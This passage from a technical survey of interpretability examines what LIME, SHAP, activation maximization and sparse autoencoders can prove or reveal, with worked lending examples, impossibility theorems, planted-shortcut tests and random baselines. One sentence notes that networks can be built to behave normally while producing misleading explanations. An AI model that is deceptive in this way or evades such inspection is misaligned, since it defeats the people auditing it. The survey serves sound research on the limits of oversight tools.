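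Text poses a more basic problem because a language model turns each token into a vector, and gradient ascent can improve the vector but not the token. Suppose "cat" has the vector (1, 0), "dog" has (0, 1), and a unit has the weights (3, 4) from the first example. The best vector of length 1 is still (0.6, 0.8), with an activation of 5, but no word has that vector. The nearest word is "dog", with an activation of 4. The loss is small here, but in a deep network, rounding several vectors to their nearest tokens can lose most of the activation, because the unit's response to one token depends on the others.

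A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token sequences, too many to try, so a search can use the gradient g to choose which token replacements to test. Changing a token's vector from e to e′ should raise the activation by roughly (e′ − e) · g. The search ranks the possible replacements by this estimate, runs the model on the best few and keeps the one that gives the highest activation. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a token is often a large change. Like plain ascent on images, this search can produce nonsense unless it includes a penalty for improbable text.

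Restricting a search to real words can greatly reduce the activation it reaches. In the vision experiments, DEXTER, a relative of DiffExplainer, looked for a prompt made of real words instead of freely adjustable vectors. For one DINOv3 latent, its best image had an activation of only 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. DINOv3 is a vision model, so this isn't a direct test on text.

Researchers often use dataset examples to explain the latents of language models. According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), the descriptions on Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues latents, appear to come from the texts that activate each latent most, with each token marked by its activation strength. Earlier work suggested that using more than five to ten such texts adds little. Another method, MaxAct*, stores the 1,000 highest activations for each latent and gives 15 texts drawn evenly from them to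 the model that writes the description. The wider sample reduces the influence of a few extreme texts but still leaves out moderate and weak activations.

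## What can be proved about each kind of explanation

The texts that activate a latent most strongly can't show whether a label based on them also fits its weaker activations. Attributions and synthetic images have a similar limitation, because each reduces a complicated function to a few numbers or a picture, and many different functions share the same explanation. Proofs can establish how much those functions may differ and what else a reader would need to know about the model to tell them apart.

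Take the lending model from earlier, f(z) = 2z₁ + 4z₂z₃, where z₁ stands for a long tenancy, z₂ for a job and z₃ for a guarantor. Compare it with two others:

g(z) = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃

h(z) = −4 + 2z₁ + 4z₂ + 4z₃

These are the surrogates that KernelSHAP and narrow-kernel LIME fitted to f, now treated as models that other lenders might use. The table gives each method's result for an applicant who has all three things. For activation maximization, each zᵢ can be any value from 0 to 1.

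| Model | Shapley values | Narrow LIME | Highest output and where | Output at (1,1,0) | Output at (0,0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | (2, 2, 2) | (2, 4, 4) | 6 at (1,1,1) | 2 | 0 |
| g | (2, 2, 2) | (2, 2, 2) | 6 at (1,1,1) | 4 | 0 |
| h | (2, 4, 4) | (2, 4, 4) | 6 at (1,1,1) | 2 | −4 |

KernelSHAP gives f and g the same scores, although losing the guarantor lowers f by 4 points and g by only 2. Narrow LIME distinguishes f from g but not from h, because f and h agree on the original application and on the three copies that each lack one thing. But f and h differ by 4 points for an applicant with none of the three things. Activation maximization can't distinguish f, g and h from one another.

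These results are exact, so more samples or a better search wouldn't help, but knowledge about the model would. Someone who knew that the lender adds up separate points for each answer could rule out f and work out the model's weights from the Shapley values.

### A linear surrogate has to be wrong somewhere

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, by Han and colleagues, treats local surrogates as cases of local function approximation. A method of this kind consists of three choices: a class G of simple functions, a neighbourhood N from which to draw altered copies of the input, and a loss ℓ that penalizes disagreement with the model. The explanation is the function s in G with the lowest average loss,

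s* = argmin E[ℓ(f(z), s(z))], with z drawn from N.

For LIME and KernelSHAP, G contains weighted sums and ℓ is squared error, so in the lending example they differ only in N.

Han and colleagues also prove a no-free-lunch result. According to the summary in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), an attribution based on altered copies always fails to match the model in some neighbourhood.

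The lending model shows why. Keep the tenancy fixed and let s be any weighted sum with an intercept. Then s(neither) − s(job only) − s(guarantor only) + s(both) = 0, because every term cancels. For f, the same combination equals 4. The surrogate's errors on these four applicants must make up the difference, so their sizes add up to at least 4:

| Surrogate for f | Neither | Job only | Guarantor only | Both |
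|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, narrow kernel | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KernelSHAP | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| LIME, all masks equal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each row adds up to exactly 4. The choice of neighbourhood determines where the errors fall but cannot remove them. Someone who knows which changes matter can therefore pick a method that is accurate for those changes. But a good fit on the chosen neighbourhood is no evidence of accuracy outside it. For example, narrow LIME fits its own four copies perfectly but is off by 4 for an applicant with neither a job nor a guarantor.

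### What Shapley values leave open near the input

The no-free-lunch result still allows a surrogate to be accurate near the input and wrong only far from it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that Shapley values can fail even very close to the input. They consider a user who has an attribution and wants to know how the output responds to a small change in one input feature.

The theorem covers any question of that kind, including three worked examples. The simplest is whether the output is sensitive to very small changes in the input feature. The second is recourse, where a rejected applicant wants to know whether raising or lowering some quantity would help. The third is the search for spurious input features, where an auditor wants to know whether an irrelevant feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray, affects the model's output.

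The theorem has four premises:

- The attribution is complete. Its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output over a baseline, which is the efficiency axiom again.
- The attribution is linear. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per input feature, each input feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.
- The input feature varies continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes some values outside the small range in question.
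- The class of possible models is rich. Whatever the model does inside that range, the class contains versions that continue it outside with straight segments of any slope.

Interventional SHAP values satisfy the first two premises, and so does Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one. A single training example outside the range is enough to satisfy the third premise, and ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy the fourth. The theorem doesn't cover LIME, which isn't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues expect similar results for conditional SHAP values but say the proof would have to be different.

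Suppose the user must decide whether the output rises or falls with the input feature. Any decision rule has two worst-case success rates, one across models whose output rises and one across models whose output falls. Tossing a coin gives 50% and 50%, while always answering "rising" gives 100% and 0%. According to the theorem, no rule that uses only the attribution has rates that add up to more than 100%.

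A model with one input feature is enough to show how the proof works. Let the input feature be income, let the baseline be an applicant with an income of 0, and suppose the actual applicant has an income of 2. Completeness alone fixes the score, which is the output at 2 minus the output at 0. Here are three models with straight lines between the listed points:

| Model near an income of 2 | Output at 0 | At 1 | At 2 | At 3 | Income's score |
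|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Falling | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Flat | −3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The rising and falling models have opposite slopes between 1 and 3, but both have a score of 0. A rule that answers "rising" with probability t when the score is 0 is right with probability t on the rising model and 1 − t on the falling one. Its two worst-case success rates therefore can't add up to more than 1.

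The general proof repeats this construction. It fixes the model's behaviour inside the range, then adjusts its behaviour outside the range until the average over the baseline gives the required score. For several input features, the proof uses models that are sums of separate functions, one for each feature, so linearity reduces the problem to one feature at a time.

Another failure appears in the flat model, where income gets 5 points even though small changes in income have no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the results. If researchers can only keep or drop each criterion, the theorem's premise about continuous values doesn't hold, but the inference is still unsafe. A criterion that adds 1 when introduced first and subtracts 1 when introduced second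 has a Shapley value of zero.

The scores are correct as comparisons with the baseline, but it is a mistake to treat them as evidence about small changes in the input. The rising model's score is 0 because the model gives an applicant with an income of 2 the same output as one with no income.

For small changes, the gradient is a better guide. In the table, the three models have gradients of 1, −1 and 0 at an income of 2, so the gradient tells them apart. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always distinguish sensitive from insensitive models if the range is small enough, although it may mislead over larger ranges. Another option is to query the model at many nearby inputs. Random queries come with a guarantee if we know a limit on how fast the output can change. For a ten-pixel watermark, the paper estimates that about 20,000 queries would detect over 90% of models that react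 to it, with no false alarms. The proof against Shapley values holds even for functions that obey such a limit.

### Predicting a unit from its extremes

Activation maximization has a simpler problem, since a maximum is the value of a function at one point. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) ask how well a user can predict the rest of the function from such a point. They generously assume that the search finds the true maximum and minimum, that the user knows the unit's activation at both, and that the user may apply any rule to predict the activation for a new input.

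If the user always guesses halfway between the lowest and highest activation, the error can't exceed half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that, for neural networks in general, no rule can guarantee a smaller error.

The proof uses two functions of a single number x between 0 and 1, both with a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1. The first stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises in a straight line to 1. The second rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 0.5 and stays there. At x = 0.5 the first gives 0 and the second gives 1, so any single prediction is off by at least 0.5 for one of them. ReLU networks can represent both functions exactly. The result still holds if we consider only networks that fit their training data as well as possible, because each function is the best fit to some dataset.

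Even a rough prediction based on a model's maximum and minimum can fail. The lending models f and g both have a maximum of 6 at (1,1,1) and a minimum of 0 at (0,0,0). But at (1,1,0), f gives 2, which is closer to the minimum, and g gives 4, which is closer to the maximum.

Geirhos and colleagues then ask what a user would have to know about the unit in advance for prediction to work:

| What the user knows about the unit | Can they always predict its activation closely? | Can they always tell whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
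|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it belongs to a trained network | No | No |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It never falls as the inputs rise, or never rises | No | No |
| It is convex (curves only upwards) | No | No |
| It can't change faster than a known limit | No | Only if the limit is low |
| It is linear with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear with one input | Yes | Yes |
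| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

The earlier unit 3x₁ + 4x₂ was easy to recover from its best input because the search limited the length of the input, so the best input pointed the same way as the weights. The result for linear units instead applies to pixels, which each have a lowest and a highest value. Within those limits, a linear unit reaches its maximum when every pixel is at one end of its range, so the best input reveals the sign of each weight but not its size. For example, the units a·x₁ + (1 − a)(1 − x₂), with a between 0 and 1, all have their maximum of 1 at (1, 0) and their minimum of 0 at (0, 1), but their activations at (1, 1) range from 0 to 1. Geirhos and colleagues note that a suitable penalty in the search could make linear units recoverable again.

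A limit on a function's slope narrows down its values between two known points only when the limit is close to the average slope between them. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. If its slope can't exceed 1, the activation must follow a straight line between those points. With a limit of 1.5, the activation at x = 0.5 must lie between 0.25 and 0.75. With a limit of 2, it could be anything from 0 to 1. Image classifiers usually have slopes too steep for such a limit to help, as adversarial examples show.

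Adding more examples with high activation doesn't solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues explain that two simple functions can share the same five or ten highest points and still behave very differently near those points, so the argument also applies to the dataset examples that activate a unit most.

Running the network on the picture still shows how strongly it activates the unit, without any assumption about the network. The theorems concern inferring from the picture what the unit "detects" in other images.

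### When an SAE can recover the true dictionary

Proofs about SAEs assume that the layer's activations are sparse sums of directions from some true dictionary, with one direction per concept. Under this assumption, researchers study when the data and the training objective determine that dictionary, a property they call identifiability. Without further conditions, identifiability fails, as in the earlier absorption example, where two different dictionaries rebuilt every activation exactly.

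Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, give conditions that rule out such alternatives. Suppose there are n concepts in all.

- Sparsity: each activation contains at most s concepts, and s stays fixed however large n is.
- Non-degeneracy: when a concept is present, its strength is not negligible on average.
- Low co-occurrence: for any two concepts, the share of one's occurrences in which the other is also present is far below 1/√n.
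- Incoherence: the cosine between any two concepts' directions approaches zero.

For data of this kind, the true directions are provably the only answer, up to an error that shrinks as n grows and some harmless differences. Another dictionary may list the directions in a different order, scale them differently, or split one concept into several directions that add up to it. The theorem doesn't require knowing n, and it holds when there are more concepts than dimensions.

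The limit on co-occurrence is the most restrictive. With 10,000 concepts, 1/√n is 1%, so any two concepts must occur together in far less than 1% of either one's occurrences. Concepts that mixed at random would easily meet this limit. If each activation contained three of the 10,000, a given concept would accompany another about 0.02% of the time. But concepts in language don't mix at random. For example, "starts with S" accompanies "short" 100% of the time. The dictionary that keeps these two concepts separate therefore violates low co-occurrence, and the dictionary that combines them violates incoherence because its two directions have a cosine of 0.71. The theorem covers neither dictionary, so it doesn't apply to the nested concepts for which absorption is a problem.

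Even when only one dictionary fits, training may not find it. Chen and colleagues address this with a new training method that adjusts each latent's offset until the latent is active on a chosen share of the data. They prove that a simplified version recovers every concept if the true directions are random and the SAE is wide enough for some latent to start in a good position for each concept. In simulations with 256 concepts, recovery fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√256, or about 6%. The proof does not cover the L1 or TopK SAEs that most researchers have trained.

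Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, study ordinary SAEs and reach a more pessimistic conclusion. Their SAE has no offsets, uses the same weights for encoding and decoding, and minimizes reconstruction error alone. They assume that concepts occur independently, each absent with probability S. They conclude that the SAE recovers the true code as S approaches 1, where an activation almost never contains two concepts at once, if no two true directions have a positive dot product and the SAE has at least as many latents as there are concepts.

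At lower sparsity, the code can be wrong even if the dictionary is right. Suppose one concept has its own dimension and a strength of 0.5, while two others have opposite directions and strengths of 1.0 and 0.8. The opposite pair partly cancels, leaving 0.2, so the SAE returns (0.5, 0.2, 0) instead of (0.5, 1.0, 0.8). This code reconstructs the activation perfectly but gives the strongest concept a lower value than the concept that was actually weakest.

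Another of their examples uses three directions 120 degrees apart, as in the earlier plane example, and a true code of (0.7, 0.5, 0.3). The SAE returns (0.3, 0, 0). Part of this loss happens before the SAE. The three directions add up to zero, so the code (0.4, 0.2, 0) produces the same activation as the true one, and no encoder could distinguish the two. The rest of the loss comes from the fixed linear encoder, which returns neither code.

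The two papers state their conditions differently:

| Condition | Chen and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | A fixed maximum number of concepts per activation | Almost never more than one concept at once |
| Overlap between directions | Cosines close to zero, positive or negative | No positive dot products |
| Co-occurrence | Far below 1/√n for every pair | Concepts occur independently |
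| Width | Wide enough for a good start, in the training result | At least n latents for recovery, exactly n for uniqueness |

The ban on positive dot products severely limits superposition. A space with d dimensions has room for at most 2d directions that satisfy it, whereas the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained had 32 latents per dimension. The pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found in their toy network also violates the ban, because neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart and so have a positive dot product. Cui and colleagues tested their theory on simulated data with 200 concepts in 20 dimensions, which have room for at most 40 directions that satisfy the ban. The data therefore can't have met the theory's conditions, although latents did respond to fewer concepts as sparsity rose, as the theory broadly suggests.

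The uniqueness claim also needs an extra condition. Suppose four concepts in a plane point north, south, east and west. A ReLU SAE with these four directions rebuilds every activation exactly, but so does one with the same directions turned by 45 degrees, so reconstruction error can't distinguish them. When only "east" is present, at strength 1, the true dictionary has one active latent, at 1, and the turned one has two, at 0.71 each. An L1 penalty would favour the true dictionary, 1 against 1.41, so identifying the concepts here depends on the sparsity term, which the analysis leaves out. A similar example undermines a related claim, that the true dictionary minimizes the error at any level of sparsity. If the true dictionary has three directions 120 degrees apart, it leaves an error on some activations that four latents along the axes would avoid.

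### Whether anyone can check the conditions

The premises of the negative theorems are easy to check, since they concern whether a network uses ReLUs and whether some training example lies outside a given range. The conditions for recovering a dictionary are harder to check because they concern the true concepts, which nobody has observed.

Researchers can count how many latents are active per token, but in a TopK SAE they choose that number themselves, so it doesn't measure how many concepts the activation contains. An SAE's width, its total number of latents, must be at least as large as the number of concepts, but the number of concepts is unknown. Making the SAE wider keeps producing new latents, which may represent new concepts or fragments of old ones.

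Measured co-occurrence can even be misleading. In the absorption example, the "starts with S" latent is off whenever the "short" latent is on, so someone who counted how often both are active would find no co-occurrence and might conclude that the condition holds. The condition is violated, but absorption removes the co-occurrence that would reveal the violation.

A researcher could instead check the learned dictionary and code directly. If the dictionary and code reconstructed every activation exactly and met all the conditions of Chen and colleagues, any other solution that did so would have to match them, apart from the harmless changes. Real SAEs don't reconstruct activations exactly. The conditions also use phrases such as "far below" and "approaches zero", which describe what happens as n grows and don't give a threshold for a dictionary of, say, 65,536 latents.

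If two SAEs trained on the same activations learn dictionaries that differ in more than order, scale and splitting, at least one of the dictionaries is not the true one. Agreement is less informative, because both SAEs may have absorbed the same concepts for the same reason.

Cui and colleagues propose giving more weight in a sparse autoencoder's loss to the parts of the activation that seem to mix fewer concepts. On the language model Pythia-160M, this raised the average score for automatically written labels by 3.8 percentage points. Better labels help the people who read them, but they also don't prove that the autoencoder has found the true dictionary, because a latent can be easy to describe without matching a direction in that dictionary.

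### Whether trained networks behave better than the worst case

The theorems on attribution and on activation maximization show that, for any way of reading the explanation, some possible model makes that reading wrong. But training doesn't produce every possible model, so real networks may avoid these cases.

Geirhos and colleagues take this reply seriously. Their counterexamples are very simple functions, and each belongs to a large family of similar ones, so there is no reason to think training couldn't produce them. But the researchers accept that some of these functions may be much less likely than others, depending on the training data. Calculating how likely each one is would require a detailed theory of which functions training produces from realistic data, and nobody has one.

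Without such a theory, the reply needs experimental evidence. A researcher would have to choose a question in advance, such as whether raising a particular input feature raises the output, and find the true answer by querying the network. The explanation would then have to predict that answer better than guessing across many trained networks, including some not used to choose the method.

Bilodeau and colleagues study the average case in two ways. The first is still a calculation, using the models axⁿ − x with a drawn from a normal distribution. They compare the sign of the attribution at x = 1 with the sign of the slope there, and prove that the signs disagree between 25% and 50% of the time if the average of xⁿ over the baseline is between 0.5 and 1. For example, the signs disagree about 31% of the time when n = 2 and the baseline is split equally between 0.8 and −0.8.

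However, the proof also assumes that the baseline averages zero, and this assumption is missing from the stated result. With n = 2 and a baseline fixed at 0.9, the signs disagree less than 1% of the time. This is expected because a baseline so close to the input makes the attribution a measure of local change. The average-case failure is real, but it depends heavily on the baseline.

Their second approach is the kind of experiment recommended in the reply. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. For 20 test inputs per network, they shifted one input feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. They then tested whether attributions could predict the best direction for recourse and which features the output was most sensitive to. SHAP values and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost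 every case. LIME and gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets.

The results on tabular data are stronger evidence against the reply than those on images. When LIME succeeds on a network where SHAP fails, an explanation could clearly answer the question. On images, every method performed close to chance. Each input feature was a single pixel, which may have so little effect on its own that the test was hard for any method, so we can learn little about superpixels from these results. The experiments also used fairly small networks and tested questions about small changes, which SHAP values are poorly suited to answer anyway.

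For activation maximization, the reply has some support from experiments in which people used synthetic images to predict, better than chance, which of two photos activates a unit strongly. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction with their theorem, because people's expectations can suit some units and mislead them on others. They also point out that the photos came from the two extremes of activation. Success on such pairs is evidence that the synthetic image resembles other strongly activating images, but a claim about the unit's general role requires predicting moderate activations, which is harder.

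Neither kind of evidence applies to a network designed to deceive, since people can build models that behave normally but yield misleading explanations.

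## Tests with known answers and random baselines

Someone who builds a deceptive network knows what it really does, so they can see that explanations of it are wrong. Researchers test explanation methods on ordinary networks in the same way, by planting a known answer and checking whether the method finds it. For example, they might train a classifier to rely on a mark in the corner of its photos. When nobody knows the answer, they can instead replace what the training learned with random values and check whether the score falls. If a sparse autoencoder with random directions does as well on a test as a trained one, a high score on that test is no evidence that training found the right directions.

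### Finding the words a simple model uses

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models simple enough to read. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews as positive or negative, and limited each model to ten words per review. The words a model used were the correct answer for that review. LIME could name up to ten words per review and was scored on recall, the share of the correct words it named.

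LIME's recall was above 90% for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. A greedy method, which removes the most influential word, then the next, until the prediction changes, did much worse on decision trees. Removing a single word often leaves a tree's prediction unchanged, so the greedy method can't tell which words matter, whereas LIME removes many words at once.

This is good evidence that LIME can find the relevant words, but little evidence that their scores are accurate. In the lending example, (2, 2, 2) and (2, 4, 4) would both have 100% recall. Recall also doesn't penalize a wrong word if a review has fewer than ten correct ones. Neither kind of model in the test is a neural network.

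In another test, Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features to the data. In the training and validation data, each occurred in 10% of the examples of one class and 20% of the other, so a model could learn to rely on it. In the test data, each was equally common in both classes. They then trained pairs of random forests that were almost equally accurate on the validation data but differed by at least 5% on the test data. A simulated user looked at some explanations, distrusted predictions that relied on artificial features, and picked the forest with fewer distrusted predictions. Over 800 runs, LIME led to the better forest more often than the greedy method did. But the simulated user knew which features were artificial, and real users rarely know in advance which features to distrust.

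### Planted shortcuts

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations can reveal a shortcut that the user doesn't already know about. They trained image classifiers to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognize dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to every image of one class as a shortcut. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut only if adding it to other images switched the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

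They then compared the heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity. As a rule of thumb, they treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for the hospital tag and the simplest method, which scores each pixel by its gradient.

| Comparison | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that uses the tag, image with a tag: heatmap against the tag's true position | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
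| Normal model, image with a tag: heatmap against the tag's true position | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Image without a tag: heatmaps of the two models against each other | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The first row shows that the heatmaps do point to the tag, but the second row shows that this is weak evidence that a model depends on it. On the dog photos, the heatmap of a model that ignores the tag matched the tag's position slightly better than the heatmap of a model that depends on it. Someone who saw the tag highlighted would wrongly conclude that both models use it.

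The third row concerns users who have no tagged images to look at. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps would not alert these users, but the numbers don't clearly show this. A high value means that the two models' heatmaps look alike, and only Guided BackProp, at 0.64 to 0.75, fits the conclusion well. The values for the other three attribution methods are fairly low. Interpreting them would require the same comparison for two models that both ignore the tag, since networks trained separately may produce different heatmaps anyway. The conclusion is probably still right in practice, because a user has only one model and no version that ignores the tag to compare it with.

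Every method did poorly at detecting the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for. TCAV, which tests whether a prediction depends on a concept the user has named, detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur.

Two other papers report similar results. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) trained a model once with the correct label for a training image and once with a wrong one, and found that the attributions for that image looked similar in both cases, whatever the method. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), Zhou, Booth and colleagues altered datasets so that they knew which attributions were correct, and found several deficiencies in three common methods. They recommend testing new attribution methods this way before they are deployed. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*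 (2022), which also studies shortcuts that the user doesn't know about, reaches the more hopeful conclusion that some explanations may detect them. It uses a measure that is comparable across types of explanation.

Adebayo and colleagues did not test LIME or KernelSHAP, so their results bear on local surrogates only indirectly. *AttributionLab* (2023) provides more direct evidence from artificial settings where the relevant input features are known. LIME's accuracy depended on how the researchers divided the image into patches. Deep SHAP, the fast approximation for neural networks, located the relevant features well but often got the sign wrong. For the terrier photo, it might correctly identify the harness as relevant but be wrong about whether the harness raised or lowered the "dog" score.

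A known edit can also serve as the planted answer. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applies SHAP to SAE latents instead of input features and tests the scores on 100 pairs that differ by one known insertion or removal. It reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen affected latent ranks above a randomly chosen unaffected one, so guessing gives 0.5. SHAP reached 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for removals, a near-chance result that an average over both would have hidden.

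### When explanations disagree

Most users of LIME and KernelSHAP have no known answer to check an explanation against, but they can compare the two methods' explanations. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) interviewed data scientists about what they count as disagreement between explanations, and used their responses to define measures of it. Of those interviewed, 84% had encountered such disagreement in their daily work.

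Disagreement shows that the choice of method matters, but it doesn't necessarily mean that a method has failed. In the lending example, narrow LIME and the Shapley values disagree about the job because they are correct answers to different questions. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy either, since two methods that fill removed patches with the same grey can make the same mistake.

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, compared LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation on 32 real datasets. Feature ablation removes or replaces individual columns and records the change in the output. The study measured whether each method's scores matched what happened when columns changed, whether small changes to the input altered the scores, and whether a few columns dominated the explanation. Explanation quality seemed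 to depend mainly on the dataset's complexity and the distribution of its columns. It did not always rise with the model's accuracy, so a lender can't assume that a more accurate model comes with more reliable explanations.

Rankings in such benchmarks partly reflect how closely each method's definition resembles that of the faithfulness measure. Suppose the measure removes one entry at a time and correlates the drops in the output with the method's scores. In the lending example, the drops are 2, 4 and 4. Narrow LIME's scores of (2, 4, 4) match them perfectly, and feature ablation would also get a perfect score because it makes the same measurement as the test. The Shapley values (2, 2, 2) have no correlation with the drops because they don't vary, even though they are the correct Shapley values.

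### Planted directions for SAEs

Nobody knows which directions an SAE should find in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues generated synthetic activations from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation as a sum of about 20 of them, with random strengths. Under the simplest form of the superposition hypothesis, activations in real layers have this structure. The researchers also gave the SAEs exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, an advantage SAEs never have in practice.

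In one version, all true directions were equally common. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for each activation, recovered 99.9% of these directions. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any direction in the dictionary.

The other version is closer to language, where a few concepts are common and most are rare. The most common directions occurred in about 6% of activations and the rarest in about three in a million. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7 to 9%.

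Almost all the directions the autoencoders recovered were common ones, so their results look better if each direction is weighted by how often it occurs. In this experiment, the most common 43% of directions account for nearly 99% of all occurrences, so TopK missed mostly directions that hardly ever appear. The most common 9% account for only about 59%, so the other three designs missed a large part of what the activations contained even by this measure. Weighting by frequency is the wrong measure for someone looking for a rare but dangerous behaviour in a model, because it gives rare directions little weight.

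The equal explained variance is the most important result because it shows that the wrong dictionary can still give a good reconstruction. With 32 directions for every dimension, many different sets of 20 directions come close to the same activation. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK does better because its strict limit makes training less likely to settle on alternatives.

They repeated the test on SynthSAEBench, a set of artificial activations whose concepts are correlated and partly nested. The numbers below are for a target of 20 active latents. Recovery here is the average cosine similarity between each true direction and its closest match in the dictionary.

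| Design | Explained variance | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

TopK again performs best, and this time explained variance ranks the four designs correctly. Explained variance can therefore help compare SAEs, but a high value doesn't show that any of them has found the true directions. BatchTopK with 100 active latents explains 89% of the variance, about as much as TopK with 20, yet its recovery is only 0.489.

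### Random baselines on real activations

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues turned to the second design. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with one part held at or near its random starting values:

- With a *frozen decoder*, the dictionary's directions stay random and only the encoder learns.
- With a *frozen encoder*, the pattern that each latent responds to stays random, and training adjusts only its threshold and its direction in the dictionary.
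- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction may move, but its cosine with its starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.

They compared these with fully trained SAEs on several tests. Probing picks the single latent that best predicts a concept, such as a text's language, and measures its accuracy, where chance is 0.5. The editing test, from the RAVEL benchmark, takes a fact such as "Paris is in France" and replaces some latents' activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer for the country to Japan and leaves other facts unchanged, such as the language spoken in Paris. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and at preserving the others.

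The table gives results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active latents. The frozen decoder uses random directions drawn with the same covariance as the real activations.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

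Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against the SAEs' 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But these are the scores of the best baseline on each test, and no single baseline does well on both. Across both models and all the baselines, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

The editing scores also need to be measured from about 0.5 rather than zero, because an edit that has no effect fails to change the chosen fact but preserves everything else. One frozen SAE on Llama-3-8B explained none of the variance and performed at chance in probing, but still scored 0.485. Measured from 0.5, the trained SAE in the table gains 0.22 and the frozen decoder only 0.05, so random directions lose most of the ability to edit. On Llama, even trained SAEs scored only about 0.53, so the test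 can barely distinguish them from frozen ones.

The soft-frozen decoder matches the trained SAE on editing, but it is less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting point. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that soft-frozen latents have practically no chance of matching an arbitrary concept's direction exactly, but each latent can still move much closer to one. When they tightened the limit to 0.95, the editing score fell to 0.681, still well above the frozen decoder's.

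Automatically written labels followed a similar pattern, with an average success rate of 0.90 for trained BatchTopK SAEs and 0.88 for soft-frozen ones. The small gap is less surprising because labels describe the encoder, which is still trained in a soft-frozen SAE. When the encoder was frozen, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

Still, some latents with random encoders had clear labels, and random directions came close to trained ones on probing. With tens of thousands of latents, a few will track almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues also cite work by Heap and colleagues, who found that SAEs produce latents even for language models with random parameters, which have learned nothing. A readable latent is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the concept. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a rejection of SAEs,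 and the numbers support that more modest claim.

The same caution applies to the paper's inference that TopK's success on artificial data doesn't carry over to real activations. The inference is based on the finding that frozen versions of TopK were also competitive with the trained version on real activations. But if these tests can't distinguish a correct dictionary from a random one, they can't show that TopK's dictionary is wrong.

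### An audit of the benchmark

Several of these tests come from SAEBench. Chanin, who helped write it, checked how reliable its measures are by repeating each test on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracking scores during training, and comparing scores with the true quality of SAEs trained on artificial data.

Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation both failed. The first starts with a deliberately biased classifier, for example one trained on data in which all doctors are men. It sets the latents most associated with the unwanted concept to zero and measures how much of the bias disappears. The second sets the latents most important for one category, such as a profession, to zero and checks whether a classifier for that category loses more accuracy than classifiers for related categories.

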